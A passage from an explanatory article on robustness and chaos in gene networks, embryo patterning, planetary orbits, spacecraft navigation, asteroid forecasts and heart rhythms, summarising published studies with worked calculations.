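Barkai and Leibler proposed this kind of mechanism in 1997 and predicted that the return would stay accurate even if protein amounts changed. Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the prediction two years later in bacteria whose amount of CheR varied about a hundredfold. The resting rate of tumbling and the time needed to adapt changed greatly, but the bacteria still returned to the rate they had before the nutrient arrived.

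The return is exact only if CheR's rate does not depend on the receptors' activity, which is a simplifying assumption. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that a close approximation may serve a cell well enough. In *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out that integral feedback guarantees a return to rest only while the input is constant, but a bacterium keeps changing its input by swimming.

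### How a cell in a fly embryo finds its position

An embryo must also form each part in the right place. In a very young fruit-fly embryo, the protein Bicoid is most concentrated at the head end and becomes scarcer towards the tail. It helps control the gap genes, which are active in broad bands along the body.

The products of four gap genes determine a cell's position to within about 1% of the embryo's length, according to *Optimization and variability can coexist*. The embryo is about half a millimetre long, so 1% is roughly the width of one cell. This precision depends on intermediate concentrations. *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* reports that one gap gene provides about two bits of information about position, twice as much as an on-off signal could, and all four provide about 4.2 bits. The boundaries between bands lie at fixed fractions of the embryo's length, so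 a longer embryo has proportionally wider bands.

The source of the precision is less clear. *Gene Expression Noise in Spatial Patterning* cites measurements in which the edge of one gap gene's band varied 2 to 7 times less between embryos than the position of the matching Bicoid concentration. That would mean errors shrink from one step of development to the next. But *Maternal patterning in early Drosophila embryos* cites a measurement in which Bicoid specified position to within 1%, which would leave the later genes little to correct. Cells may not be able to respond to Bicoid that accurately, though, and the later genes would then still have to turn a rough estimate into a precise pattern.

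### A pattern that tolerates unknown constants

The segment polarity genes then maintain the boundaries between the embryo's segments. In 2000 von Dassow and colleagues modelled these genes with equations that contained about 50 constants, such as reaction rates. Nobody had measured the constants, so the team chose them at random, thousands of times, and checked whether the model turned the early pattern into the correct final one. Ingolia (2004) reports in *Topology and Robustness in the Drosophila Segment Polarity Network* that about 0.5% of the random sets worked, and that his own rerun gave 0.61%.

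Half a per cent is a large share for 50 constants. If each constant had to fall within an acceptable range independently of the others, a random value would need about a 90% chance of being acceptable to produce that share, because 0.9⁵⁰ is about 0.005. The constants are not independent, however, and *Shape, Size, and Robustness* found that the model was particularly vulnerable to changes in certain combinations of them.

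Ingolia traced the tolerance to positive feedback. Two of the genes promote their own activity, so under the right conditions each can stay either on or off indefinitely. A cell then only has to remain in the state it started in. He worked out four inequalities that the constants must satisfy for this to happen. Of all the random sets of constants, 8.2% satisfied them, compared with more than 90% of the successful sets.

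The model's success is weaker evidence about real flies than it first appears. Von Dassow and colleagues added two interactions to make the model work, and these created the feedback. The model also lost the correct pattern when its cells divided, as they do in a real embryo. Ingolia changed the interactions to match newer experiments, and his version kept the pattern through cell division for many randomly chosen sets of constants.

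### Kauffman's random networks

If so many constants hardly matter, a model may not need them. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* describes how Albert and Othmer replaced the fly equations with genes that are either on or off, and still predicted the patterns of normal and mutant embryos with significant accuracy. Stuart Kauffman introduced such models, called Boolean networks, in 1969.

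In a random Boolean network, each gene receives inputs from K others. A table lists whether the gene will be on or off at the next step for every combination of inputs, and each entry in the table is "on" with probability p. Suppose that one gene flips. Each gene that receives input from it now uses a different entry in its table. The two entries differ if one is on and the other off, which has probability 2p(1 − p). A gene affects K others on average, so the expected number of genes that change at the next step is

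s = 2Kp(1 − p)

This is the average sensitivity, s. With p = 0.5 and K = 2, s is exactly 1, so a flip neither spreads nor dies out on average. With the same p and K = 3, s is 1.5, and one flip leads to about 58 changed genes after ten steps in a very large network. Uneven tables reduce s. With p = 0.8 and K = 3, s is 0.96, and the flip's effect slowly dies out.

Researchers call networks with s above 1 chaotic, and the logarithm of s serves as a Lyapunov exponent. They use the term more loosely here than elsewhere, because a finite network of switches that follows fixed rules must eventually repeat itself. But the textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) notes that a cell with a chaotic gene network could need the lifetime of the universe to complete one cycle, so the repetition may not matter in practice. Kauffman had proposed that each cell type corresponds to one of the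 network's lasting patterns, which a cell must be able to reach and keep. He suggested that real networks operate near s = 1, at the "edge of chaos", where they would be stable enough to function and flexible enough to adapt.

### Three surveys of published models

Biologists have since built many Boolean models of real processes, such as cell division and immune responses. *Logic and connectivity jointly determine criticality in biological gene regulatory networks* (Daniels, Kim and colleagues, 2018) calculated the average sensitivity of 66 of them and found values clustered around 1. Random networks with the same number of connections and the same average p were much more chaotic.

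The difference lies largely in the rules. Most real genes in the models follow canalizing rules, in which one input can settle the outcome alone. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (Kadelka, Butrie and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a gene that either of two proteins can switch on unless a repressor blocks it. While the repressor is present, the two proteins make no difference. If all combinations are equally likely, flipping the repressor changes the outcome three quarters of the time, and flipping each protein changes it a quarter of the time. The gene's sensitivity is the sum of these three fractions, 1.25, compared with an average of 1.5 for random rules with three inputs. A gene that needs three proteins at once has a sensitivity of 0.75.

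Kadelka and colleagues examined 122 models with more than 5,000 rules. In 94.4% of the rules, the inputs form a complete ranking, in which each input can settle the outcome if those above it have not. The average sensitivity of the models was 1.0014. Such rules have an expected sensitivity of 1 however many inputs they have, so this average doesn't show that evolution favoured the edge of chaos. *Nested canalizing functions minimize sensitivity and simultaneously promote criticality* (2021) adds that networks near the critical value also have almost the lowest sensitivity possible, so evolution may have selected for stability alone.

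*Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos* (Park, Costa and colleagues, 2023) more directly challenged the view that these networks are critical. Average sensitivity counts the changes after a single step. In very large random networks, this count is enough to predict long-run behavior, but the cell models are small and not random. Park and colleagues therefore ran 72 models for thousands of steps and made two corrections.

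They held each model's external inputs fixed. Nothing in the model resets an external input such as a hormone signal, so flipping it permanently changes the cell's circumstances. All but nine of the models had such inputs. In a model of gut microbes, the one-step sensitivity fell from about 1 to 0.39 when only internal components could flip.

They also ignored differences in timing. In a model of cell division in thale cress, a small plant, flipping the state of one component changed more than 1.2 components on average after one step, and the runs with and without the flip never converged when all components updated simultaneously. But both runs were repeating the same cycle, one slightly ahead of the other. Comparing each component's average activity over time removed the difference.

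| Survey | Models | What the survey measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels and colleagues | 66 | changes one step after a flip, including flips of external inputs | close to 1 |
| Kadelka and colleagues | 122 | the same | 1.0014 on average |
| Park and colleagues | 72 | lasting changes in average activity after an internal flip | above 1 in only two models |

The surveys therefore agree more than their titles suggest. A flip typically affects about one other component at first, and the network later corrects most of the damage. In a model of spreading tumour cells, most flips disappeared almost immediately, but the few that survived pushed the cell towards a very different fate. Park and colleagues also caution that each model covers only one process, so whole cells, which link many processes, could still be near the critical point.

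### Whether modellers built in the stability

Biologists who model a cell type already know that the cells are stable. If the model does not settle into the known state, they usually revise it until it does. Von Dassow and colleagues did this by adding two interactions. Long-term stability in published models is therefore partly a result of how people build them. Kadelka and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out such bias, although they think the patterns are consistent enough to be real.

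Experiments on living cells avoid this problem. *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types* (2019) reviews studies in which researchers disabled single yeast genes and counted how many other genes changed in activity. The counts followed the distribution expected at the critical point, and a data set of 1,200 mutants suggested that yeast is slightly on the stable side of it. This is better evidence against strongly chaotic gene networks than any survey of models. But disabling a gene is a permanent change, so these experiments don't show whether a cell recovers from a brief one.

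### Hidden variation and random differences

Canalization can fail when something damages the mechanisms behind it. Hsp90 is a protein that helps many other proteins, including several that carry signals during development, keep their working shape. In 1998 Rutherford and Lindquist reported that when a mutation or a drug impaired Hsp90 in fruit flies, some flies developed deformed eyes, legs, wings or other parts. The kind of deformity depended on the flies' ancestry. After the researchers bred from the deformed flies for several generations, the deformities continued to appear even in flies with normal Hsp90.

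Rutherford and Lindquist concluded that the flies had carried the responsible gene variants all along and that Hsp90 had hidden their effects. In 2010, Specchia and colleagues offered another explanation for some of the deformities. They found that impaired Hsp90 also lets mobile pieces of DNA move and cause new mutations. Neither explanation involves chaos, since the deformities ran in families. But both mean that tests on normal embryos can greatly underestimate how much embryos would vary under stress.

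Cells with identical genes also differ by chance. A cell may contain only a few copies of a molecule, and if the copies appear and disappear independently, their number fluctuates by about √n around an average of n. That is about 32% of the average for ten copies and 1% for ten thousand. Elowitz and colleagues demonstrated such randomness in 2002 by giving bacteria two identically regulated genes for fluorescent proteins of different colours. The balance of colours varied from cell to cell, which differences in the cells' general condition would not explain, because they would have affected both colours alike.

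Healthy embryos usually suppress these differences. In normal *C. elegans* worms, the same cell always gives rise to the gut. In 2010 Raj and colleagues studied worms with mutations in the genes that control this step, and found that some genetically identical embryos formed gut cells while others did not. The activity of one gene had become highly variable, and the outcome depended on whether that activity passed a threshold. A planner could estimate the share of embryos that would fail to form gut cells, but could not tell from their genes which ones would fail.

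### Proposed chaos in NF-κB

The best-known proposal of true chaos in gene regulation concerns NF-κB, a protein that controls many genes involved in immunity. After a cell receives the signalling protein TNF, the amount of NF-κB in its nucleus can rise and fall repeatedly. Heltberg and colleagues studied a five-variable model of this oscillation in *On chaotic dynamics in transcription factors*. *A simple method for detecting chaos in nature* describes how weak oscillations in TNF make the model's NF-κB oscillate regularly, while strong ones make it chaotic. A strong outside rhythm can also make other oscillators chaotic, including heart cells.

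*Noise Induces Hopping between NF-κB Entrainment Modes* describes simulations in which chaotic oscillations that began almost identically diverged after a few cycles. In *Temperature Controls Onset and Period of NF-κB Oscillations*, Heltberg, von Borries and colleagues (2022) found that a regularly varying temperature could also produce chaos in a model. The evidence for chaos in both papers comes from models. Chaos would be hard to confirm in living cells because records from single cells are short and noisy, and random noise can also make NF-κB jump between rhythms. For this chaos to occur in the body, the body would also have to supply a strong, regular rhythm of TNF. Even then, a doctor would mostly need to know the average response of many cells, which can be predictable when each cell's oscillation is not.

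### Changing a system that resists change

Robustness makes a cell's behaviour easier to predict but harder to change. In Park and colleagues' models, briefly flipping a random internal component had at most about a one-in-five chance of altering the cell's eventual pattern of activity, and usually a much lower one. Lasting changes to the right parts work better. Adding nutrients only temporarily changes how often a bacterium tumbles, but changing its amount of CheR shifts its resting rate of tumbling. *Concepts in Boolean network modeling* (Schwab, Kühlwein and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers also use Boolean models to look for promising targets.

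Cancer drugs often meet this resistance. The drug vemurafenib blocks a mutated form of the protein BRAF that drives some tumours. It shrank tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the mutation, but in only about one in twenty bowel cancer patients with the same mutation. Prahallad and colleagues reported in 2012 that blocking BRAF in bowel cancer cells activates another growth signal, EGFR, through feedback. In a later trial, about 20% of bowel cancer patients with the mutation responded to a combination of drugs that blocked both, compared with 2% on standard treatment. Once researchers knew about the feedback, they could predict the resistance and design a treatment around it.

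Biologists can move a cell into a different valley of Waddington's landscape. In 2006 Takahashi and Yamanaka turned mouse skin cells into cells much like those of an early embryo by adding four genes. Far fewer than one cell in a hundred changed. Those that did could keep their new state after the added genes stopped being active, because the cells' own genes now maintained it.

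## Planetary orbits and spaceflight

Astronomers understand the laws that govern the planets far better than biologists understand those that govern a gene network, and can forecast eclipses centuries ahead. The planets' orbits are chaotic, but errors in predicting them grow so slowly that chaos hardly affects a flight to another planet. Errors grow much faster near certain points in space and when an asteroid passes close to a planet.

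### Chaos among the planets

In the 1980s computers were too slow to follow every planet around the Sun for hundreds of millions of years, so the French astronomer Jacques Laskar averaged out the motion around each orbit and kept only the slow changes in the orbits' shape and tilt. His equations had more than 150,000 terms, but a computer could solve them in 500-year steps and cover 200 million years in a few hours.

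Laskar found in 1989 that the inner planets (Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars) have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (Laskar, 2012) gives the example of a 15-metre error in the Earth's position, which grows to about 150 metres in 10 million years and to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. This tenfold growth every 10 million years corresponds to a Lyapunov time of 4.3 million years. With exactly 5 million, the final error would be about 7 million kilometres. Measuring the Earth's position to 15 millimetres instead of 15 metres would extend the forecast by only 30 million years.

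Sussman and Wisdom confirmed the figure of 5 million years in 1992 without averaging the equations, according to *Surfing on the Edge* (2007). The paper also points out that the Solar System is stable for practical purposes. Nobody can predict where the Earth will be on its orbit in 100 million years, but its orbit will almost certainly be much the same.

### Mercury's future and passing stars

Mercury is the planet most likely to leave its present orbit. To estimate the risk, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 possible futures of the Solar System over 5 billion years, roughly the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant. The runs differed only in the initial size of Mercury's orbit, which varied in steps of 0.38 millimetres over a total range of less than a metre. Each run took nearly four months to compute, according to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), an account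 by Laskar's institute, IMCCE.

In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became stretched enough for it to hit Venus or the Sun. Science News' *Solar system's future could be bumpy* reports that the earliest collision came after 1.76 billion years. In one run, Mars passed within 800 kilometres of the Earth after about 3.3 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations of that case. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, and Venus did in 18.

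The risk to Mercury would be much higher without general relativity. Mercury's orbit slowly rotates, and Jupiter could stretch the orbit severely if this rotation matched the rate of one of the slow cycles in Jupiter's orbit. Relativity speeds up the rotation of Mercury's orbit from 5.15 to 5.58 arcseconds a year, further from the Jupiter cycle's rate of 4.25. Laskar reports that the chance of a collision would be about 60% under Newton's laws alone.

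These runs treated the Solar System as isolated. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, added passing stars. A star of mass M that passes at speed v and distance b disturbs the planets in proportion to

2GM/(vb²)

where G is the gravitational constant, so a star that passes twice as close has four times the effect. In 1,000 runs with realistic stars, five lost at least one planet, compared with one in 1,000 runs where the stars had a thousandth of their mass. Because these numbers were too small for a reliable comparison, Kaib and Raymond ran further sets in which the Solar System always met an unusually disruptive star. They estimate that stars raise Mercury's risk by 50% to 80% and give the Earth about a 0.2% chance of a planetary collision or ejection. Pluto, which earlier studies had found completely stable, has about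 a 5% chance of losing its present orbit.

*Stellar encounters in the solar neighbourhood and the special case of GJ 710* (2026) recalculates the Sun's encounters with other stars from measurements by the Gaia space telescope. GJ 710 will pass in about 1.3 million years, at roughly 10,000 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. By the formula above, it will disturb the planets several hundred times less than the weakest of Kaib and Raymond's disruptive stars.

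Passing stars also seem to have had little effect on the Earth's orbit over the past 56 million years. Geologists use calculations of that orbit to interpret ancient climates, and a simplified model had suggested that passing stars made the calculations unreliable for times earlier than about 50 million years ago. Zeebe (2025), in *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions*, ran more than 400 simulations that included the Moon and the Sun's slight flattening, and found no such effect over the 56 million years.

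### A flight to Pluto

NASA's New Horizons spacecraft left the Earth in January 2006 and passed Pluto in July 2015, having travelled about 5 billion kilometres. The trip took nine and a half years, about two millionths of the inner planets' Lyapunov time. Over that period, chaos in their orbits enlarges a prediction error by about 0.0002%.

Ordinary errors mattered far more. If a spacecraft leaves one centimetre per second too fast and nothing corrects it, it will be about 3,000 kilometres off course after nine and a half years. Rockets are much less accurate than that. The one that launched the James Webb Space Telescope came within 3 metres per second of its target speed, which *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (2022) describes as well within specification. Pluto's position was also uncertain, because astronomers had observed it for less than one orbit.

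New Horizons had to fly through a 100-by-150-kilometre box, and its engineers had to know the time of closest approach to within 100 seconds because the spacecraft carried out stored commands at fixed moments (Holdridge, Guo and colleagues, 2023, *Encounter Design, Planning, and Navigation*). It was travelling at nearly 14 kilometres per second, so a 100-second error would have put it almost 1,400 kilometres from the position its camera commands were written for.

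New Horizons made nine course corrections on the way to Pluto, according to SatNews (2015). The first changed its speed by 5 metres per second, and The Planetary Society's *Where is New Horizons now?* reports that engineers planned another, of 12 metres per second, for two days later. Later corrections were much smaller. One in June 2010 added about half a metre per second, and the last, two weeks before the flyby, changed the speed by 27 centimetres per second.

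Small corrections work if engineers make them early. On 10 March 2015, a burn changed the speed of NASA's Pluto probe by about 1.1 metres per second. Over the 126 days left before the Pluto flyby, that moved the probe about 12,000 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. *NASA Probe Makes Record-Setting Engine Burn on Path to Pluto* gives the expected effect as a delay of 14.5 minutes and a sideways shift of 3,442 kilometres. Ten days before the flyby, moving the probe as far would have required a speed change of about 14 metres per second.

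But engineers know the error better if they wait. They needed the last pictures of Pluto to aim accurately enough for the target box, so they removed the error in stages as their estimates improved. They could not expect to measure the distance to Pluto accurately until three or four days before the flyby, which was too late to change course, so they prepared to send the spacecraft new data for pointing its cameras, though this proved unnecessary. Holdridge and colleagues later calculated that New Horizons had passed about 45 kilometres and 88 seconds off target.

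Neither the forecast nor the corrections would have worked alone. Engineers chose each burn by predicting how far off target the spacecraft would be, but a prediction made at launch could not have accounted for errors they had not yet measured.

### Unstable orbits near L1 and L2

Two points on the line through the Sun and the Earth, each about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, are useful places for telescopes. L1 lies towards the Sun and L2 away from it. A spacecraft at either point keeps pace with the Earth, but a small displacement grows. If x is the displacement along the Sun–Earth line, y the displacement in the direction of the Earth's motion and n the Earth's angular speed, then approximately

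x″ = 2ny′ + 9n²x

y″ = −2nx′ − 3n²y

Solutions that grow as exp(λt) must satisfy

λ⁴ − 2n²λ² − 27n⁴ = 0

which gives λ ≈ 2.5n. Since n is 2π per year, the growth time 1/λ is about 23 days. *Euclid. I. Overview of the Euclid mission* (2024) gives 22 to 23 days for the wide orbit of the Euclid space telescope around L2, and says that without corrections it would escape after about 90 days.

Engineers know in advance which motion will grow, as they do with the drifting plasma in a tokamak, and they can correct it with small pushes. Webb also orbits L2, and its planners scheduled a correction every 21 days. An error grows about 2.5-fold in that time. *Lateral constraint for thin glass shell* (2023) cites planned velocity changes totalling 24.88 metres per second over 10.5 years, or about 2.4 metres per second a year. For a telescope of about six tonnes, that takes a few kilograms of propellant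 a year. Webb needed fewer corrections than planned. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (2023) reports that controllers skipped three during its first months because the required change was negligible, and that by 2023 they were firing the thrusters about once every six weeks.

Frequent corrections save fuel because they catch errors while they are small, but they interrupt observations. Euclid needs about six hours for each correction. Its planners therefore assumed a correction every 28 days and allowed up to 7 metres per second of velocity change a year.

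### Travelling on little fuel

The same instability can carry a spacecraft a long way. With a growth time of 23 days, a displacement of 100 kilometres grows to roughly 100,000 kilometres in about five months. Engineers can choose the initial push so that the natural motion carries the spacecraft towards its destination, much as Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method uses small pushes to steer a chaotic system. However, the journey takes longer, and steering errors grow too.

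ISEE-3, launched in 1978 to study the solar wind, was the first spacecraft to orbit L1. In 1982 its controllers used a small burn to start it drifting away. They then guided it through the region beyond the Earth and past the Moon five times, and the last pass sent it towards the comet Giacobini–Zinner. Although it was not designed to visit a comet, it became the first spacecraft to do so when it flew through Giacobini–Zinner's tail in September 1985.

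The Japanese spacecraft Hiten did not have enough fuel to enter orbit around the Moon by the usual route, so Edward Belbruno and James Miller, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, found another. In 1991 Hiten flew out to about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where the Sun's gravity changed its orbit so that it returned to the Moon slowly enough for the Moon to capture it temporarily without a large braking burn. The trip took about five months instead of a few days.

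Genesis collected particles of the solar wind near L1 from 2001 to 2004. Its designers chose a return route that needed very little fuel and took it past the Earth towards L2 before bringing it home, so that its capsule would reach Utah in daylight. The spacecraft followed the route accurately, but the capsule crashed because engineers had installed its parachute-release sensors backwards.

### Asteroids that pass close to the Earth

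When an asteroid passes close to the Earth, the Earth's gravity bends its path by an amount that depends strongly on the distance. A small error in the estimate of that distance therefore causes an error in the asteroid's predicted orbital period, and the error in its predicted position grows with every later orbit. Repeated close passes can make the orbit chaotic.

Apophis, an asteroid about 340 metres wide, will pass about 32,000 kilometres above the Earth's surface on 13 April 2029. Astronomers once feared that it might pass through a "keyhole" that day, a region about 600 metres wide that would have put it on course to hit the Earth in 2036. Differences in position of up to 600 metres in 2029 would have grown to as much as the Earth's diameter, about 12,700 kilometres, in seven years, a magnification of about 20,000 times. This would also have made the asteroid easier to deflect, because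 moving it by a kilometre before the pass would have been enough to make it miss the keyhole. Radar measurements in 2021 ruled out a collision for at least a century.

The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, caused a more recent alarm. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 rose as high as 3.1% (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*). Such estimates often rise before they fall, because new observations first rule out paths on either side of the Earth. Further observations ruled out a collision with the Earth but left a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon.

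In February 2026, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues observed asteroid 2024 YR4 with the Webb telescope and reported the results in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026). The asteroid was too faint for telescopes on the ground, and would remain so until 2028. Before these observations, its predicted position in 2032 had a standard deviation of 23,000 kilometres in the most uncertain direction, and the paths that hit the Moon filled a strip about 2,600 kilometres wide near the middle of the predicted range. A normal distribution with these values gives about a 4% chance of impact. Webb's observations cut the standard deviation to 720 kilometres and put the strip about 28 standard deviations from the best estimate. The asteroid should miss the Moon's centre by 22,900 kilometres, give or take 800.

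Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, may have found the asteroid in images from 2016. These would give a closest distance of 22,001 ± 49 kilometres, which agrees with Webb's result, but the detections will be hard to confirm before 2028. The asteroid comes close to the Earth and Moon roughly every four years, but Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that Webb's observations rule out a collision with either for at least 100 years. Astronomers can rule out a collision long before they can predict the asteroid's exact position.

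### Satellites in low orbit

A few hundred kilometres up, the thin air slows a satellite at a rate of

a = ½ρv²C_D A/m

where ρ is the density of the air, v the satellite's speed, C_D its drag coefficient, A its frontal area and m its mass. The density is hard to forecast because radiation and storms from the Sun heat the upper atmosphere and make it expand. An error δa in the drag puts the satellite out of position along its orbit by about

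(3/2) δa t²

after a time t. For a typical small satellite at 400 kilometres, a 15% error in the density leads to an error of about 3 kilometres after a day and 145 kilometres after a week. This growth follows the square of time and is not exponential, so the satellite's orbit need not be chaotic for forecasts to fail within days.

In February 2022 SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites into a very low orbit just before a magnetic storm. The storm increased the drag on the satellites by up to half, and about 40 fell back into the atmosphere.

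Operators normally cope by tracking satellites continually and updating their forecasts. If a collision looks too likely, they can move a working satellite, but not debris. Forecasts of where a dead satellite will fall are especially poor. The predicted time of re-entry is commonly uncertain by about 20% of the time remaining, so a forecast made a day ahead is uncertain by roughly five hours. The satellite circles the Earth about three times in that period, so the debris could land almost anywhere along its path.

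## Heart rhythms and brain activity

Heart muscle and nerve cells both signal with electrical pulses, and recordings of both show irregular patterns that can look chaotic. The clearest evidence of chaos comes from small clusters of heart cells in a dish, where experimenters predicted the irregular rhythms before they saw them. The evidence that a healthy person's heartbeat is chaotic is much weaker. In the brain, the timing of individual pulses may well be chaotic, but it is unclear how much that unpredictability affects what a person does.

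### Heart cells under regular pulses

A cluster of cells from the heart of a chick embryo beats on its own. In 1981 Guevara, Glass and Shrier stimulated such clusters with brief electrical pulses at regular intervals. In *Bifurcation and Chaos in a Periodically Stimulated Cardiac Oscillator* (1983), Glass, Guevara and colleagues explain how they predicted the response.

The effect of a pulse depends on when it arrives. Let φ be the fraction of the beat cycle that has passed by then, T₀ the natural length of the cycle and T its length after the pulse. The pulse in effect shifts the cluster to a new phase

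g(φ) = 1 + φ − T/T₀

and if the next pulse follows after a time τ, it arrives at the phase

φ′ = g(φ) + τ/T₀

without any whole-number part. The team measured g with single pulses and then used the second formula to predict what a long series of pulses would do.

For example, suppose a pulse at phase 0.3 lengthens the cycle by 10%, so that g is 0.2. If the pulses come every 1.1 natural cycles, the next one also arrives at phase 0.3, and the cluster beats once per pulse. This rhythm is stable only if small timing errors shrink, which requires the slope of g at that phase to lie between −1 and 1. If the slope is below −1, each error changes sign and grows, and the cluster starts to alternate between two kinds of beat, a period doubling like those of the logistic map.

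One cluster had a natural cycle of about 434 milliseconds. The calculation for it gave two-beat, four-beat and chaotic patterns when the pulses came every 460 to 490 milliseconds. In the experiment, pulses every 490 milliseconds produced both a four-beat pattern and an irregular one.

The team had predicted these patterns, which makes them much stronger evidence than an irregular record alone. But Glass and colleagues caution that noise may explain some of the irregularity, and they could not find the patterns that the map predicted only in narrow ranges. Long stimulation also changed the cells. One cluster switched from a one-beat to a two-beat rhythm even though the pulses stayed the same.

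### The dispute over the healthy heartbeat

The time between a healthy person's heartbeats varies constantly, even at rest. Babloyantz and Destexhe (1988), in *Is the normal heart a periodic oscillator?*, analysed electrocardiograms from four people and concluded that the variation was chaotic. Part of their evidence was the correlation dimension, which roughly measures how many variables the motion involves. The dimension is D if the share of pairs of states within a distance r of each other grows as r^D. They found values from 3.6 to 5.2. Goldberger (1991), in *Is the normal heartbeat chaotic or homeostatic?*, suggested that ageing and disease can reduce the complexity of a healthy heartbeat.

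Kanters, Holstein-Rathlou and Agner (1994), in *Lack of evidence for low-dimensional chaos in heart rate variability*, used a surrogate data test to compare heartbeat records from ten healthy people who were lying down with randomised copies of those records. The copies had almost the same correlation dimension as the real records, so the dimension reflected ordinary correlations between beats. The real records contained some deterministic structure that the copies lacked, but forecast errors grew more slowly than they would in low-dimensional chaos.

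In 2008 the journal *Chaos* invited researchers to settle whether the normal heart rate is chaotic. PhysioNet's *Is the Normal Heart Rate Chaotic?* supplied 15 shared records, each about a day long: five from healthy people, five from patients with heart failure and five from patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers. In June 2009 the journal published an essay by Leon Glass and eight papers, whose conclusions differed.

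In *Is the normal heart rate “chaotic” due to respiration?*, Wessel, Riedl and Kurths (2009) found that nearby states separated in all 15 records, but pointed out that this does not establish chaos. They then recorded one healthy person's heartbeat, breathing and blood pressure. A model that used only earlier beats explained 77% of the variation in the beat intervals. Adding breathing raised this to 88%, and adding blood pressure raised it to 96%. When they replaced the recorded breathing in the model with a perfectly regular rhythm, the model's heartbeat became regular and nearby states practically stopped separating.

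Much of what looked like chaos in this person's heart therefore came from irregular breathing. Someone who has only the heartbeat record can't tell such outside influences from the heart's own dynamics. Nerves also influence the heartbeat. When researchers kept volunteers' activity and posture nearly constant, they still found complex variation, but the variation became simpler when drugs blocked the nerves that regulate the heart. Randomness inside the heart can also mislead. In *Heart Rate Variability Series is the Output of a non-Chaotic System*, Bianco, Scarciglia and colleagues (2024) cite models in which the random release of a chemical messenger near the heart's pacemaker produces a rhythm that could be mistaken for chaos.

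A separate study, *Chaotic Signatures of Heart Rate Variability and Its Power Spectrum in Health*, made the strongest claim for chaos in 2009. It used noise titration, which adds noise to a record until a nonlinear model no longer predicts the next value better than a linear one. The study attributed rapid chaotic variation in young people's heart rates to chaotic breathing, but said the chaos might be partly random. Other researchers showed that noise titration also gives positive results for some non-chaotic signals. *Characterizing heart rate variability by scale-dependent Lyapunov exponent* measured error growth separately at different scales and found that all three kinds of heartbeat record were mostly random.

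Bianco and colleagues retested the 15 records and 70 others with a version of the 0–1 test that allows for noise. They counted scores above 0.9 as chaotic, and no record came close. The highest score among the 15 was 0.52. They had tuned and checked the method on simple one-variable maps, which are poor models of a heart. However, the method's only errors on those maps were to classify regular systems as chaotic, which makes its finding that none of the records was chaotic more credible.

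Doctors can use the variation without resolving the dispute. Wessel and colleagues used two simple linear measures to completely separate the healthy people, the heart-failure patients and the fibrillation patients from one another, though this is easier with only 15 people than it would be in a clinic.

### Fibrillation

Ventricular fibrillation is a much better candidate for chaos. The heart's lower chambers quiver instead of contracting together, and the person dies within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm.

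Glass, in Physics Today, describes the heart as an excitable medium, in which a small but sufficient stimulus sets off a large response. Normally a wave of excitation sweeps through the muscle and dies out, because the tissue behind it needs a few tenths of a second to recover. But if the wave breaks against a scar or a patch that has not yet recovered, its free end can curl round and re-excite the tissue behind it, forming a spiral wave that keeps rotating. A single steady spiral makes the heart beat fast but regularly. When spirals break up into many shifting fragments, the heart fibrillates.

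One way for waves to break starts with the alternation that Glass's group saw in chick cells. Heart cells stay active for longer if they have had more rest since the last beat. If beats come at a fixed interval T, and a(n) is how long a cell stays active in beat n, then

a(n + 1) = f(T − a(n))

where f gives the active time that follows each amount of rest. If the slope of f is 1.2, a beat that lasts 5 milliseconds too long causes one that is 6 too short, then one that is 7.2 too long. Long and short beats alternate, and a wave can break where it meets cells that are still recovering from a long one. *Effects of Pacing Site and Stimulation History on Alternans Dynamics* notes that this simple map captures only the first step. Real tissue also has memory and internal calcium cycles, several mechanisms can cause fibrillation, and researchers have not established which route leads from alternation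 to chaos.

*Generation of ECG signals from a reaction-diffusion model spatially discretized* cites experiments that suggest ventricular fibrillation is chaotic in both space and time. In simulations that Lilienkamp, Christoph and Parlitz published in 2017, the chaotic spiral waves eventually died out on their own, but their average lifetime grew exponentially with the area of the tissue. Turbulence in a pipe also dies out on its own near its onset. The simulation results may help explain why fibrillation often stops without treatment in small animals but rarely in people.

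### Stopping fibrillation without forecasting it

A standard defibrillator delivers a shock, typically of 120 to 360 joules through the chest, that excites most of the heart muscle at once, without tracking the waves. The waves then have no recovered tissue to move into, and the heart's natural pacemaker usually takes over again. Near the minimum effective energy, the same shock may work one time and fail the next, so doctors who implant defibrillators have traditionally left a margin of about 10 joules above that minimum.

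Strong shocks are painful and can injure the heart, so researchers have looked for gentler methods. In 1992, Garfinkel and colleagues reported that they had induced an irregular rhythm in pieces of rabbit heart with the drug ouabain and then controlled it. Their method was like Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's, but a computer made the small corrections by triggering beats early. In most attempts, the tissue settled into a repeating rhythm.

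This success was not good evidence that the original rhythm was chaotic. In 1995 Christini and Collins used the same kind of control to regulate a non-chaotic model neuron that fired irregularly only because of noise.

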